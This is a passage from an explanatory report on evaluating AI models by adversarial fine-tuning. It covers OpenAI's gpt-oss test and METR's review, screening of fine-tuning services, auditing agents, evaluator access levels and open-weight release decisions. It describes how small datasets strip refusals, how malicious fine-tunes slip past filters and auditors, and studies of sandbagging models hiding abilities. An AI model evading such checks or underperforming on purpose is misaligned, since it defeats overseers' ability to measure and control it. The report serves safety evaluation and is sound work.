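In biology, this leaves little room for error. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, so the answer could change if the researchers failed to bring out even a modest amount of the model's ability. They left out the filtered text, and the training data they did use was small and had obvious gaps. The cybersecurity data, for example, covered codebreaking exercises well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their use of a near-final checkpoint is a smaller concern, because Wallace and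 colleagues say its abilities were similar to the released model's.

The tests are also only an indirect measure of the danger that the threshold describes. High capability in biology means being able to help a novice create a threat, but no novices took part. Most of the questions were harmless substitutes that tested steps where people tend to get stuck. A high score doesn't prove that a novice could follow the model's advice, and a model that fails to find errors in a procedure might still give useful help with other steps. Because gpt-oss handles only text, it would also be less useful for laboratory problems that someone has to see, which these tests mostly don't cover.

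The claim that gpt-oss added little to existing open-weight models is better supported. The researchers did not fine-tune its rivals, mainly because they lacked the capacity, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do in the worst case. They partly allowed for this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. Giving the rivals the same training would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead, so the comparison is more likely to overstate what gpt-oss added than to understate it. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that ranked gpt-oss-120b below both DeepSeek R1-0528 and a version of Qwen3 in general ability, which also suggests that those rivals had at least as much potential. Still, they might not have gained as much from the training as gpt-oss did.

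But test scores don't measure how easy a model is to use. Artificial Analysis noted that gpt-oss-120b was much smaller than the DeepSeek and Qwen models, and OpenAI designed it to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. An adversary who couldn't afford to run or fine-tune the larger models might gain something from gpt-oss even if all the models scored the same. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider ease of use.

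### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts of test runs (METR, 2025). The draft's results came from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the full experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI asked for recommendations on catastrophic risk that would improve the tests or bring out more of the model's ability, and that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

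METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, although METR's table adds up to eight. METR considers five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth partly addressed. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations across all the reviewers and says it acted on 11.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A mistake in that test could therefore have changed the verdict. An earlier version had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added training closer to the ProtocolQA task and reported refusals separately from lack of ability. A reviewer had suggested removing ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because no other test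 gave the same information.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability. It replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

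Without these criteria, outsiders can't check the central judgement, because the biology results look quite different depending on the rule. On tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beats an expert at the 80th percentile but falls short of the experts' most common answers, so whether it matches experts depends on which baseline OpenAI uses. If a High model must match experts on every test, the ProtocolQA result alone keeps gpt-oss below the threshold, but if most tests are enough, both gpt-oss and o3 might already be above it. The model card gives a few indicative thresholds, such as 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but not how OpenAI combines them.

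METR was also not asked to consider actors, such as the biology start-up in its example, with more resources than the assumed adversary. Wallace and colleagues recognise that ordinary scientific training could give a model dangerous skills as a by-product, but they tested only what they could achieve with their own budget and data.

The review's independence was limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published paper with a confidential draft and dealt with how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria, the one urgent matter that METR still considered unresolved.

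### A comparison from 2025

The comparison models all date from 2025, so the results show only how gpt-oss compared with models from that year. OpenAI's own models have since passed the level used for comparison. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Scoring below o3 is therefore a much weaker claim about a model's place among current systems than it was when gpt-oss came out, though it is still relevant to whether the model is dangerous in itself.

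Open-weight models have also improved. The research organisation Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 149.7 on its index of general capability, and Grok 4.3 Beta, a closed model from the same month, at 148.9. A model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro might respond to malicious fine-tuning very differently from gpt-oss, so OpenAI's finding can't be assumed to apply to it. Fine-tuning may also be able to make gpt-oss itself more capable now than it could in 2025. Its weights are the same, but people can now train it on answers from stronger models, which produced larger gains in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiments.

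It is unclear whether OpenAI or anyone else has repeated the full test on a newer model. The peer-reviewed version of the study, presented by Wallace and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR, still tests gpt-oss and compares it with the closed model o3. It concludes that the release caused limited "net new harm". OpenAI later published the gpt-oss-safeguard models, but according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, these are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content under safety policies, not a new generation of models.

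SecureBio has run its four biology tests on a later pre-release model, which scored higher on virology troubleshooting than any other model it had tested. Those scores show how far capabilities have advanced, but they can't replace a worst-case test, which would have to measure the model again after training it as an adversary would. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High, and developers would then probably need new ways to stop people from training models for harmful tasks.

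## Closed models: customers' fine-tuning and evaluators' access

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and decides who else may fine-tune it. Customers want to fine-tune the model to suit their work, and outside evaluators want to find out what it could do after more training. Developers have long sold fine-tuning to customers, with filters to catch abuse, but outside evaluators have often only been able to prompt the model.

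### Which closed models customers can fine-tune

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues used in 2023 to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. From 6 January 2027, no customer can start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It set 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. OpenAI doesn't describe the closure as a safety measure in the notice.

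Customers can still fine-tune some OpenAI models through Microsoft, which sells them on its Foundry platform. Google sells fine-tuning of its own models.

| Seller | Closed models | Who can start new training in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models | Existing active customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, with RL | Customers whom Microsoft approves |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Existing customers |
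| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud customers |

Microsoft (2026) moved RL fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a preview to full commercial support in May 2026, but customers still need approval to use it. It had already extended GPT-4o training for current customers (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). Microsoft lists 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 models. Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026 (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*). Earlier in the year, it had offered a preview for two older Flash models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku became available for fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud service in 2024.

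Customers can't always fine-tune a developer's newest model. The GPT-5 version in OpenAI's own service dates from August 2025. OpenAI plans to retire it there on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol instead. Having access to an older model limits what an adversary could gain from the service, but that model can still be dangerous, and it can be trained on the answers of newer ones.

These services give customers less control over a model than downloading its weights would. Microsoft trains low-rank adapters instead of adjusting all the weights, and customers use the tuned model through its platform. The provider can therefore inspect the data, test the tuned model, monitor its use and switch it off. But as Stanford HAI argued in a 2024 policy brief, fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

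### What the providers check

A provider can screen a fine-tuning job at three points. The first is the training data. Microsoft checks it automatically when the customer uploads it, and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. The customer doesn't pay for a blocked job and gets a message naming the kinds of harm found, such as violence or self-harm.

The second check comes after training, when the provider tests the new model before anyone can deploy it. Microsoft tests for potentially harmful responses. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes tests in categories that include hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI blocks the model if it misses the pass threshold set for any category. It then tells the customer which categories failed, so that an honest customer can correct the training data.

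A tuned model can pass these tests and still be less safe than the original. If a category has 200 test requests and a provider allows 5% of the responses to fail, a model that went from one harmful response to nine would still pass. The tests also check for harmful responses, so they might not show that training had made the model more skilled in a hazardous field. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

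The third check is moderating requests and responses once the model is in use. Microsoft's approval process for GPT-5 also checks the customer, which may deter people who don't want to identify themselves.

Screening examples one at a time can miss a harmful dataset, because a dataset can have a harmful effect that no single example reveals. The dataset needn't be large either. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples, and ten were enough in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

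### Agents that audit fine-tuning jobs

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried to catch adversarial fine-tuning that the simpler checks miss. They gave an AI agent the training data and let it query the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent formed a hypothesis about the purpose of the training, tested it on both models, and gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. It needed both models because a harmful response counts against the customer only if the original model would have refused.

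The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested it on eight malicious fine-tunes, based on published attacks that had got past the existing defences, and five harmless ones. All were made from GPT models through OpenAI's service. With each set of tools, the agent audited every fine-tune 20 times, giving 160 audits of malicious fine-tunes and 100 of harmless ones.

A provider has to choose the score at which it blocks a job. A lower cut-off catches more attacks but blocks more jobs from honest customers. The table shows how many malicious audits the agent flagged when the researchers allowed no false alarms and when they allowed it to flag 1% of the harmless audits.

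| What the auditor could do | Detection with no false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Run a standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Read training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Read examples and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a safety test adapted to its findings | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of all the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |
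| Read examples and question both models, in ten audits that a further agent reviewed | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The standard safety test did poorly because some of the altered models behaved almost normally on it. The agent learned what to look for by reading the training data, and adapting the test to those findings more than doubled detection. Every attack was caught at least some of the time.

The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because it depends on allowing one false alarm in 100 harmless audits, a rate of 1%. With none allowed, the same auditor caught only 6.2%. The result for ten audits with a reviewer barely changed between the two cut-offs, so it is probably more reliable, though that method costs several times as much to run. The harmless audits also covered only five fine-tunes. Even if they had covered 100 unrelated fine-tunes and raised no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could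 plausibly be as high as 3%.

How useful such an auditor would be depends on how rare malicious customers are. If *r* is the share of jobs that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *dr* / [*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)].

If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor, with a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, would catch about six of them and flag about 100 harmless jobs, so only 5% of its alarms would be real. If one job in 20 were malicious, 75% of its alarms would be real. In the first case, a provider that blocked every flagged job would mostly block honest customers. It would be better to have people review the roughly 106 flagged jobs, which is far less work than reviewing all 10,000.

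About four of the ten malicious jobs would still get through. An adversary could improve these odds by choosing a type of attack that the auditor rarely catches, or by trying again. If each attempt independently had a 56.2% chance of detection, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 82%. But a provider could close the account after the first detection, so retrying would require new accounts and, where the service requires approval, new approvals.

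Some false alarms pointed to real problems. A model fine-tuned on a language with little available text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or helpful. Egler and colleagues had labelled the fine-tuning job harmless because it had no harmful intent, but Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary data can also weaken refusals. A provider would want to know about such a model whatever the customer intended. However, a persistent auditor can get almost any model to misbehave, and may then blame the fine-tuning.

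The researchers failed to distract the auditor with misleading training data, but they expect that a sophisticated adversary might succeed. They avoided the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards stopped it from engaging with some of the material it would have had to inspect. A provider would therefore need an auditor that is allowed to read what an attacker writes. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still often evade the system, and they leave monitoring of the deployed model to later work.

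### Levels of access for evaluators

A service with these filters is poorly suited to evaluators, who need to train on the data that the filters are meant to block. It also usually becomes available after the model's release, too late for a finding to affect the decision to release it. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat evaluators' access separately and describe it in terms of what evaluators can do with the model, what they are told about it, and how long they have.

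They divide access to the model itself into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. This level can include a helpful-only model, versions saved during training, the model's unedited reasoning, and the option to switch off safety classifiers (separate filters that check requests and responses). Grey-box access gives evaluators limited use of the model's internals. They can see some activations and the probability of each output token, and they can fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets them view and change all the activations, see the gradients (which training uses to adjust each weight), and fine-tune with a custom loss function.

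The paper's short definition puts fine-tuning under white-box access, but its detailed table divides it between two depths. With fine-tuning on custom data, evaluators choose the examples and the developer's usual measure of error applies. With a custom loss function, they also decide what counts as an error. For instance, an evaluator might train a model to translate contracts and penalise it for changing its answers to unrelated questions:

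custom loss = error on the translations + λ × change on unrelated questions.

A larger λ better protects the model's other abilities. Evaluators could raise λ to avoid the kind of damage that left some fine-tuned models willing to comply with everything but able to do little. The table has no separate entry for RL. Microsoft's service for GPT-5 seems to fall between the two, since customers can influence what the training rewards but don't control how it adjusts the weights.

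Token probabilities reduce the need for repeated sampling. Suppose a model gives a certain one-word answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who samples 100 answers has a 13% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities sees the 2% straight away.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine these depths with information and time, and they relate the levels to the wording of the European Union's code of practice. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

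| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, including a helpful-only model and the option to turn classifiers off | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls and classifier responses | Adds all activations and gradients, a custom loss function and direct use of the classifiers |
| Information | The standing instructions, topics left out of the training data, a description of the safeguards, and statements about internal test results | Adds detailed methods of the internal tests and the settings used in deployment | Adds full internal reports, the make-up of the training data and the design of the agent software |
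| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with a significant jump in capability | Models whose release depends on the results |

Fine-tuning thus enters at AL2, which the paper calls the current state of the art and clearly within developers' reach. The first claim needs some care, because the paper's precedents show that companies have provided most of the parts of AL2 at some time, but not that an evaluator has received them together for an unreleased model. The precedents for fine-tuning, token probabilities and sampling controls date from 2022 and 2023, and the one for fine-tuning is access that OpenAI had offered to the public. The examples from 2025 concern evaluators' access to safety classifiers and details of other safeguards.

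The three aspects can't fully replace one another. More information helps evaluators little if they have no time to read it, and even complete knowledge of the training data won't expose every hidden behaviour. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, for example when token probabilities save the time that repeated sampling would take. But evaluators generally need more time to use deeper access.

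### What a helpful-only model can't show

Developers sometimes offer a helpful-only model instead of fine-tuning access. Such a model works well for testing what someone could do if they got past the original model's refusals. With the classifiers switched off too, it is a good stand-in for a successful jailbreak. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 this way when it compared o3 with gpt-oss.

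Prompting a model, even one that doesn't refuse, doesn't show what further training would do. Kaunismaa and colleagues' models had already stopped refusing before the training that improved their chemistry, so an evaluator who had only prompted them before then would have missed that gain.

A helpful-only model may also hide abilities, as the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' auditing games still did after training against refusals. Evaluators given only such a model might have no good way to tell whether a low score was the model's limit.

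| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | How the product responds to the prompts tried | What happens when its safeguards fail |
| Helpful-only model with classifiers off | What the model can do for someone who gets past its safeguards | Whether training would bring out or add more |
| Fine-tuning on custom data | How much a given set of examples improves the model, and whether refusals survive training | Whether a different training method would do better |
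| Fine-tuning with a custom loss, plus activations and gradients | Whether methods tailored to the model find more | What better-funded or later adversaries could do |

The developer also makes the helpful-only model, and evaluators have to trust that it did this well. If some reluctance remains, or if the training damaged the model, the scores will be too low. With fine-tuning access, evaluators could check this by training away any remaining refusals themselves.

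For many closed models, getting a helpful-only version is still more urgent than getting fine-tuning access. Providing one takes the developer little effort, since it may already have one for its own tests, and it addresses the attack that outsiders can attempt when they can only prompt the model. Fine-tuning access adds the most when adversaries might train the model or when evaluators suspect that prompts have missed something.

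### What evaluators have received

Published accounts up to late 2025 suggest that evaluators' access was mostly black-box and often brief. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. They report that Anthropic gave outside evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 were the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

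A week is very little time for a fine-tuning test. The blue team in the auditing games had the equivalent of two people for one working week and ran out of time, even though its five models were already prepared. Evaluators in a real test may also have to learn an unfamiliar interface and repeat runs that fail.

Access had improved in other ways. Some evaluators could read the model's reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal from a lack of ability. OpenAI also gave METR a statement, useful but hard to check, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. OpenAI and Anthropic let the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test several versions of their safety classifiers, and supplied details such as the classifiers' scores, design and known weaknesses. This was unusually deep access to a model's safeguards, but it is different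 from permission to train the model.

Google appears less often in these accounts. Charnock and colleagues report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have let users adjust how a model selects its next token. They found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model.

Evaluators have sometimes fine-tuned closed models through ordinary fine-tuning services, as METR did with GPT-4. In its test of gpt-oss, OpenAI did the training itself, while outsiders reviewed the method and helped test the result. The weights were about to become public, so OpenAI had little reason to protect them from reviewers. But a developer could use the same arrangement for a closed model without letting anyone else train it.

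Charnock and colleagues relied on public documents and acknowledge that actual access may differ from what companies and evaluators have disclosed. Confidential agreements could grant generous access or impose severe restrictions.

### The case for fine-tuning access

The simplest argument is that someone could steal a closed model's weights and fine-tune them without any of the checks described above. Evaluators can estimate how much worse such a theft would be than misuse through prompts. A developer could use that estimate to decide how much to spend on protecting the weights, but would need it before a theft happened.

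Developers also let customers fine-tune closed models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by May 2026 approved Microsoft customers could train it with RL under full commercial terms. A pre-release test that used only prompts would not have covered that use. The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations, recommends that evaluators get fine-tuning access whenever users can fine-tune the model. This is a sensible minimum, provided that evaluators also get access when a developer adds fine-tuning to a model already on sale.

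The argument from missed abilities applies even if nobody outside the company will ever train the model. A better prompt may still bring out an ability that earlier prompts did not. Fine-tuning can expose that ability earlier, and Che and colleagues found that its results also help predict how well untried prompt attacks will work. Charnock and colleagues add that better access can reduce false alarms, because evaluators with more time and information are less likely to mistake an odd result for a dangerous ability.

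Finally, outsiders can't verify a developer's own fine-tuning test unless they can repeat some of it. A developer that trains a model badly will report a reassuringly low score, and nobody who sees only the score can tell that better training would have raised it. Even a little access would help. If evaluators trained the model on one task where the developer claimed to have reached the model's limit, and the score rose sharply, they would have good reason to doubt the developer's other results.

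### The case against it

What evaluators learn by fine-tuning a model would also help an attacker. Someone could steal that information from the evaluators, who may have weaker security than the developer. An evaluator could also misuse the fine-tuned model. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely but don't dismiss them, and note that a worrying result could embarrass the developer if it became public.

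Intellectual property is a separate concern, and a stronger reason to restrict some kinds of access than others. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Activations and gradients reveal more, and in some circumstances could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator who uploads examples and then questions the tuned model sees none of these. The main danger of ordinary fine-tuning access is therefore the altered model and the knowledge of how to make it, while white-box access adds a greater risk to the developer's trade secrets. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

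The developer's staff also have to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a release, when they are busiest. If the model changes during the evaluation, the evaluators may have results for a version that the company never sells.

One objection to testing closed models by fine-tuning them is that a test should match what users can do. If no customer can fine-tune a model and its weights are well protected, fine-tuning may reveal a danger that almost nobody could bring about. Che and colleagues' results partly support this objection, because fine-tuning sometimes recovered far more of the removed knowledge than any of their prompt attacks did. A developer that relied only on the fine-tuned score could hold back a model that was safe to sell through a service.

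This objection is a good reason to interpret fine-tuned scores carefully, but a weaker reason not to measure them, because the developer can report them alongside the scores from prompting and say which adversary each one represents. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service strengthens the objection only somewhat, as long as Microsoft continues to sell fine-tuning for OpenAI's models.

These arguments favour basing evaluators' access on the model's abilities and on whether customers will be able to fine-tune it. A helpful-only version is probably enough for a small update to a modestly capable model that customers can't fine-tune. The case for letting outside evaluators fine-tune is much stronger if the model is close to a dangerous capability threshold, or if the developer intends to sell fine-tuning. In the second case, the evaluators' fine-tuning could wait until shortly before the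 service opens, so that it wouldn't delay the model's first release.

### Ways to give access safely

Evaluators can train a model without holding its weights. They send training examples through a controlled interface to the developer's servers, which train the model and let them query it. Customers' fine-tuning services already work this way, so a developer that runs one has most of the necessary software and would mainly have to remove the filters for trusted accounts. A developer that closes its service, as OpenAI is doing, may have to keep part of it running just for evaluators.

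The developer can limit what each account can do. Charnock and colleagues suggest measures that other industries use for outside inspections, including accounts that expire automatically, access to only the material a person's role requires, and logs of everything each user does. The developer can also split duties between people. For example, the person who writes the training examples need not be able to query the finished model. Each of these measures makes it harder for one careless or dishonest evaluator to cause a serious leak.

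An interface protects the developer better than it protects the evaluator. The developer could read any training data and test questions stored on its servers and, in principle, train its next model to do well on them. Evaluators with unpublished questions may therefore be reluctant to upload them.

Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's data. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Each party would put in its own material, and only results that both had agreed on would come out. Zero-knowledge proofs let one party prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the numbers that went into it, so a developer might prove that the model under test was the one it planned to release.

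Neither method is ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues say these tools must become easier to operate and more efficient on large calculations, and that enclaves still need all parties to be online at once. Training would probably be harder to run with these tools than prompting, since it takes more computation per example and updates weights as well as reading them.

On-site work needs no new technology. Evaluators use the developer's machines at its offices, and the developer can screen them beforehand, escort them and stop them from taking files away. This suits white-box methods, which show evaluators sensitive data from inside the model. But it takes a lot of staff time, and evaluators who depend on the developer for files and passwords may find it harder to pursue an unwelcome result.

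Confidentiality agreements discourage leaks but have a similar drawback. They can give the developer a say in what evaluators publish, as OpenAI had over METR's account of the gpt-oss review. An agreement could instead list in advance which kinds of detail must stay secret, such as training data and ways around safeguards, and leave evaluators free to publish their scores and conclusions.

If a developer won't let outsiders train a model under any of these arrangements, it can train the model itself to the evaluators' specification. The evaluators would choose the tasks, the amount of training and the checks for a poor result, then test the tuned model through an ordinary interface. They would still have to trust the developer to train it competently, but they could check this by including a task on which they already know how much a similar model improves. If the developer's version improves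 much less, the training was probably at fault.

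## Deciding whether to release weights

If a fine-tuning test of a closed model misses a danger, the developer can still tighten its filters, suspend customers or withdraw the model. None of these measures works once people have downloaded the weights. According to the UK AI Security Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, control who has access and recall the model.

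The score after worst-case fine-tuning matters more for an open-weight release, because everyone gets fine-tuning access on the first day. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, researchers have fine-tuned away a closed model's refusals too, but doing so is far cheaper with public weights, and nobody can reverse it. One team removed the refusals of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200.

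A developer that wrongly withholds weights can also publish them later, after losing some months of benefit, but it can't undo a mistaken release. That is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before a release than before a delay, though delay has downsides too.

### Leaving room for later gains

One way to set a safety margin for later attackers is to use a trend in spending, as in the earlier example. Another is to retrain older models with current methods and measure how much their scores have risen since release.

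In an invented example, a developer treats 70% on a test of hazardous skills as dangerous. Its new model scores 56% after worst-case fine-tuning. The test has 400 questions, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either way. The developer also retrains three older models, two years after their release, and their scores rise by 5, 8 and 11 points. Then

projected score = score after fine-tuning + random error + later gain.

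With the average later gain of 8 points, the projection is 56 + 5 + 8 = 69%, which is just low enough for the developer to publish. With the largest gain, it is 72%, which is too high. Using the largest gain is safer because the decision can't be reversed, but the data cover only three older models, and the next could easily gain more.

The Chinese company Z.ai has shown how large a later gain can be. It released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026 and unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, both have the same base model and every improvement came from post-training (the fine-tuning and RL that follow pre-training). Z.ai says that cyber capability developed faster than the company expected, and that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws.

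An 11-point margin might have been far too small for GLM-5.2. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, both closed models. Doubling GLM-5.2's score would add 21.4 points and put it ahead of both. However, the claimed gains are Z.ai's own, and few attackers could match a developer's data and computing power. The margin could reasonably be much smaller for a small criminal group than for a well-funded company or state.

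### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer can assess a model's absolute risk, which is how dangerous it is in total, or its marginal risk, which is how much danger it adds to what people can already download. OpenAI assessed both for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add some new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

Meta relied more heavily on marginal risk when it published the weights of its Code World Model. It found that the model was less capable than other open-weight models and inferred that the release was safe. Meta did not include malicious fine-tuning in its evaluation because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But malicious users without that expertise can use altered versions that experts share.

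The argument for considering marginal risk is that holding a model back protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already available. But each release can also raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 56% after fine-tuning, a score of 70% is dangerous, and developers consider a release acceptable if it raises the best available score by no more than 4 points. If five developers then publish one model each, the best score could reach 76%, even though every release was considered acceptable.

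| Release | Best open model before | New model after fine-tuning | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 59% | 62% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 62% | 65% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 65% | 68% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 68% | 71% | 3 points | 15 points |

All five releases meet the rule, yet together they cross the danger threshold. The last developer added no more than the others did. An absolute limit of 70% would have stopped the fifth release, and a limit of 10 points on the total increase since a fixed date would have stopped the fourth.

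Small tests make this problem worse. On a test with only 52 questions, like OpenAI's, a gain of 3 points would be smaller than the random error, so all five developers could correctly report no significant difference from existing models.

Absolute limits have a different weakness. Once somebody has published a model that scores 71%, another developer prevents little harm by withholding an equal one. Marginal comparisons also depend on what would have happened without the release, which people often struggle to agree on (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). If a rival would have published an equal model four months later, the release adds four months of access. But the rival can make the same argument about the next developer, and then nobody takes responsibility for the rise in risk. It is better to use both measures, with an absolute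 limit that stays fixed when competitors publish.

### The benefits of openness

Withholding weights deprives users of several benefits. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to a provider, adapt it to their work, and rely on it because no provider can change or retire it. These benefits matter in medicine, for example. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched its closed model o3 on HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations, and suggests that open models could help most in global health, where privacy and cost can limit the alternatives.

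Open models can also cost less to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices benefit attackers, but also the universities and small companies that couldn't otherwise afford such models.

Safety research also depends on open weights. Most of what researchers know about removing refusals and restoring unlearned knowledge comes from experiments on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, because outsiders could train those models and examine their activations. AISI says some of its research needs access to weights.

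The claim that openness helps defenders is more disputed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones and some in the Linux kernel. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

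Zhang gives a more general reason for doubt, which is that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to protect every weak point, often with AI tools that are not reliable enough for critical systems. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. The examples from Z.ai and Hugging Face show that defenders use open models, but they do not show whether the same releases helped attackers more.

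In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts. The agency also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act as capabilities grew. Its conclusion was explicitly provisional, and open models have since become far more capable.

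### How long defenders have to prepare

The most capable models have usually been closed, so defenders get some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing the release date of a new open model with that of an earlier closed model that performs about as well.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models released since January were on average four months and 8 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general capability.

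| Measurement | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
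| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. On AISI's short cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than one released seven months earlier. The forum post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch AI test models in simple, standardised software instead of the coding tools that developers train them to use.

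The trend is uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from around three months in October 2025 to four, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Both trends could be real, since the two organisations measured different skills.

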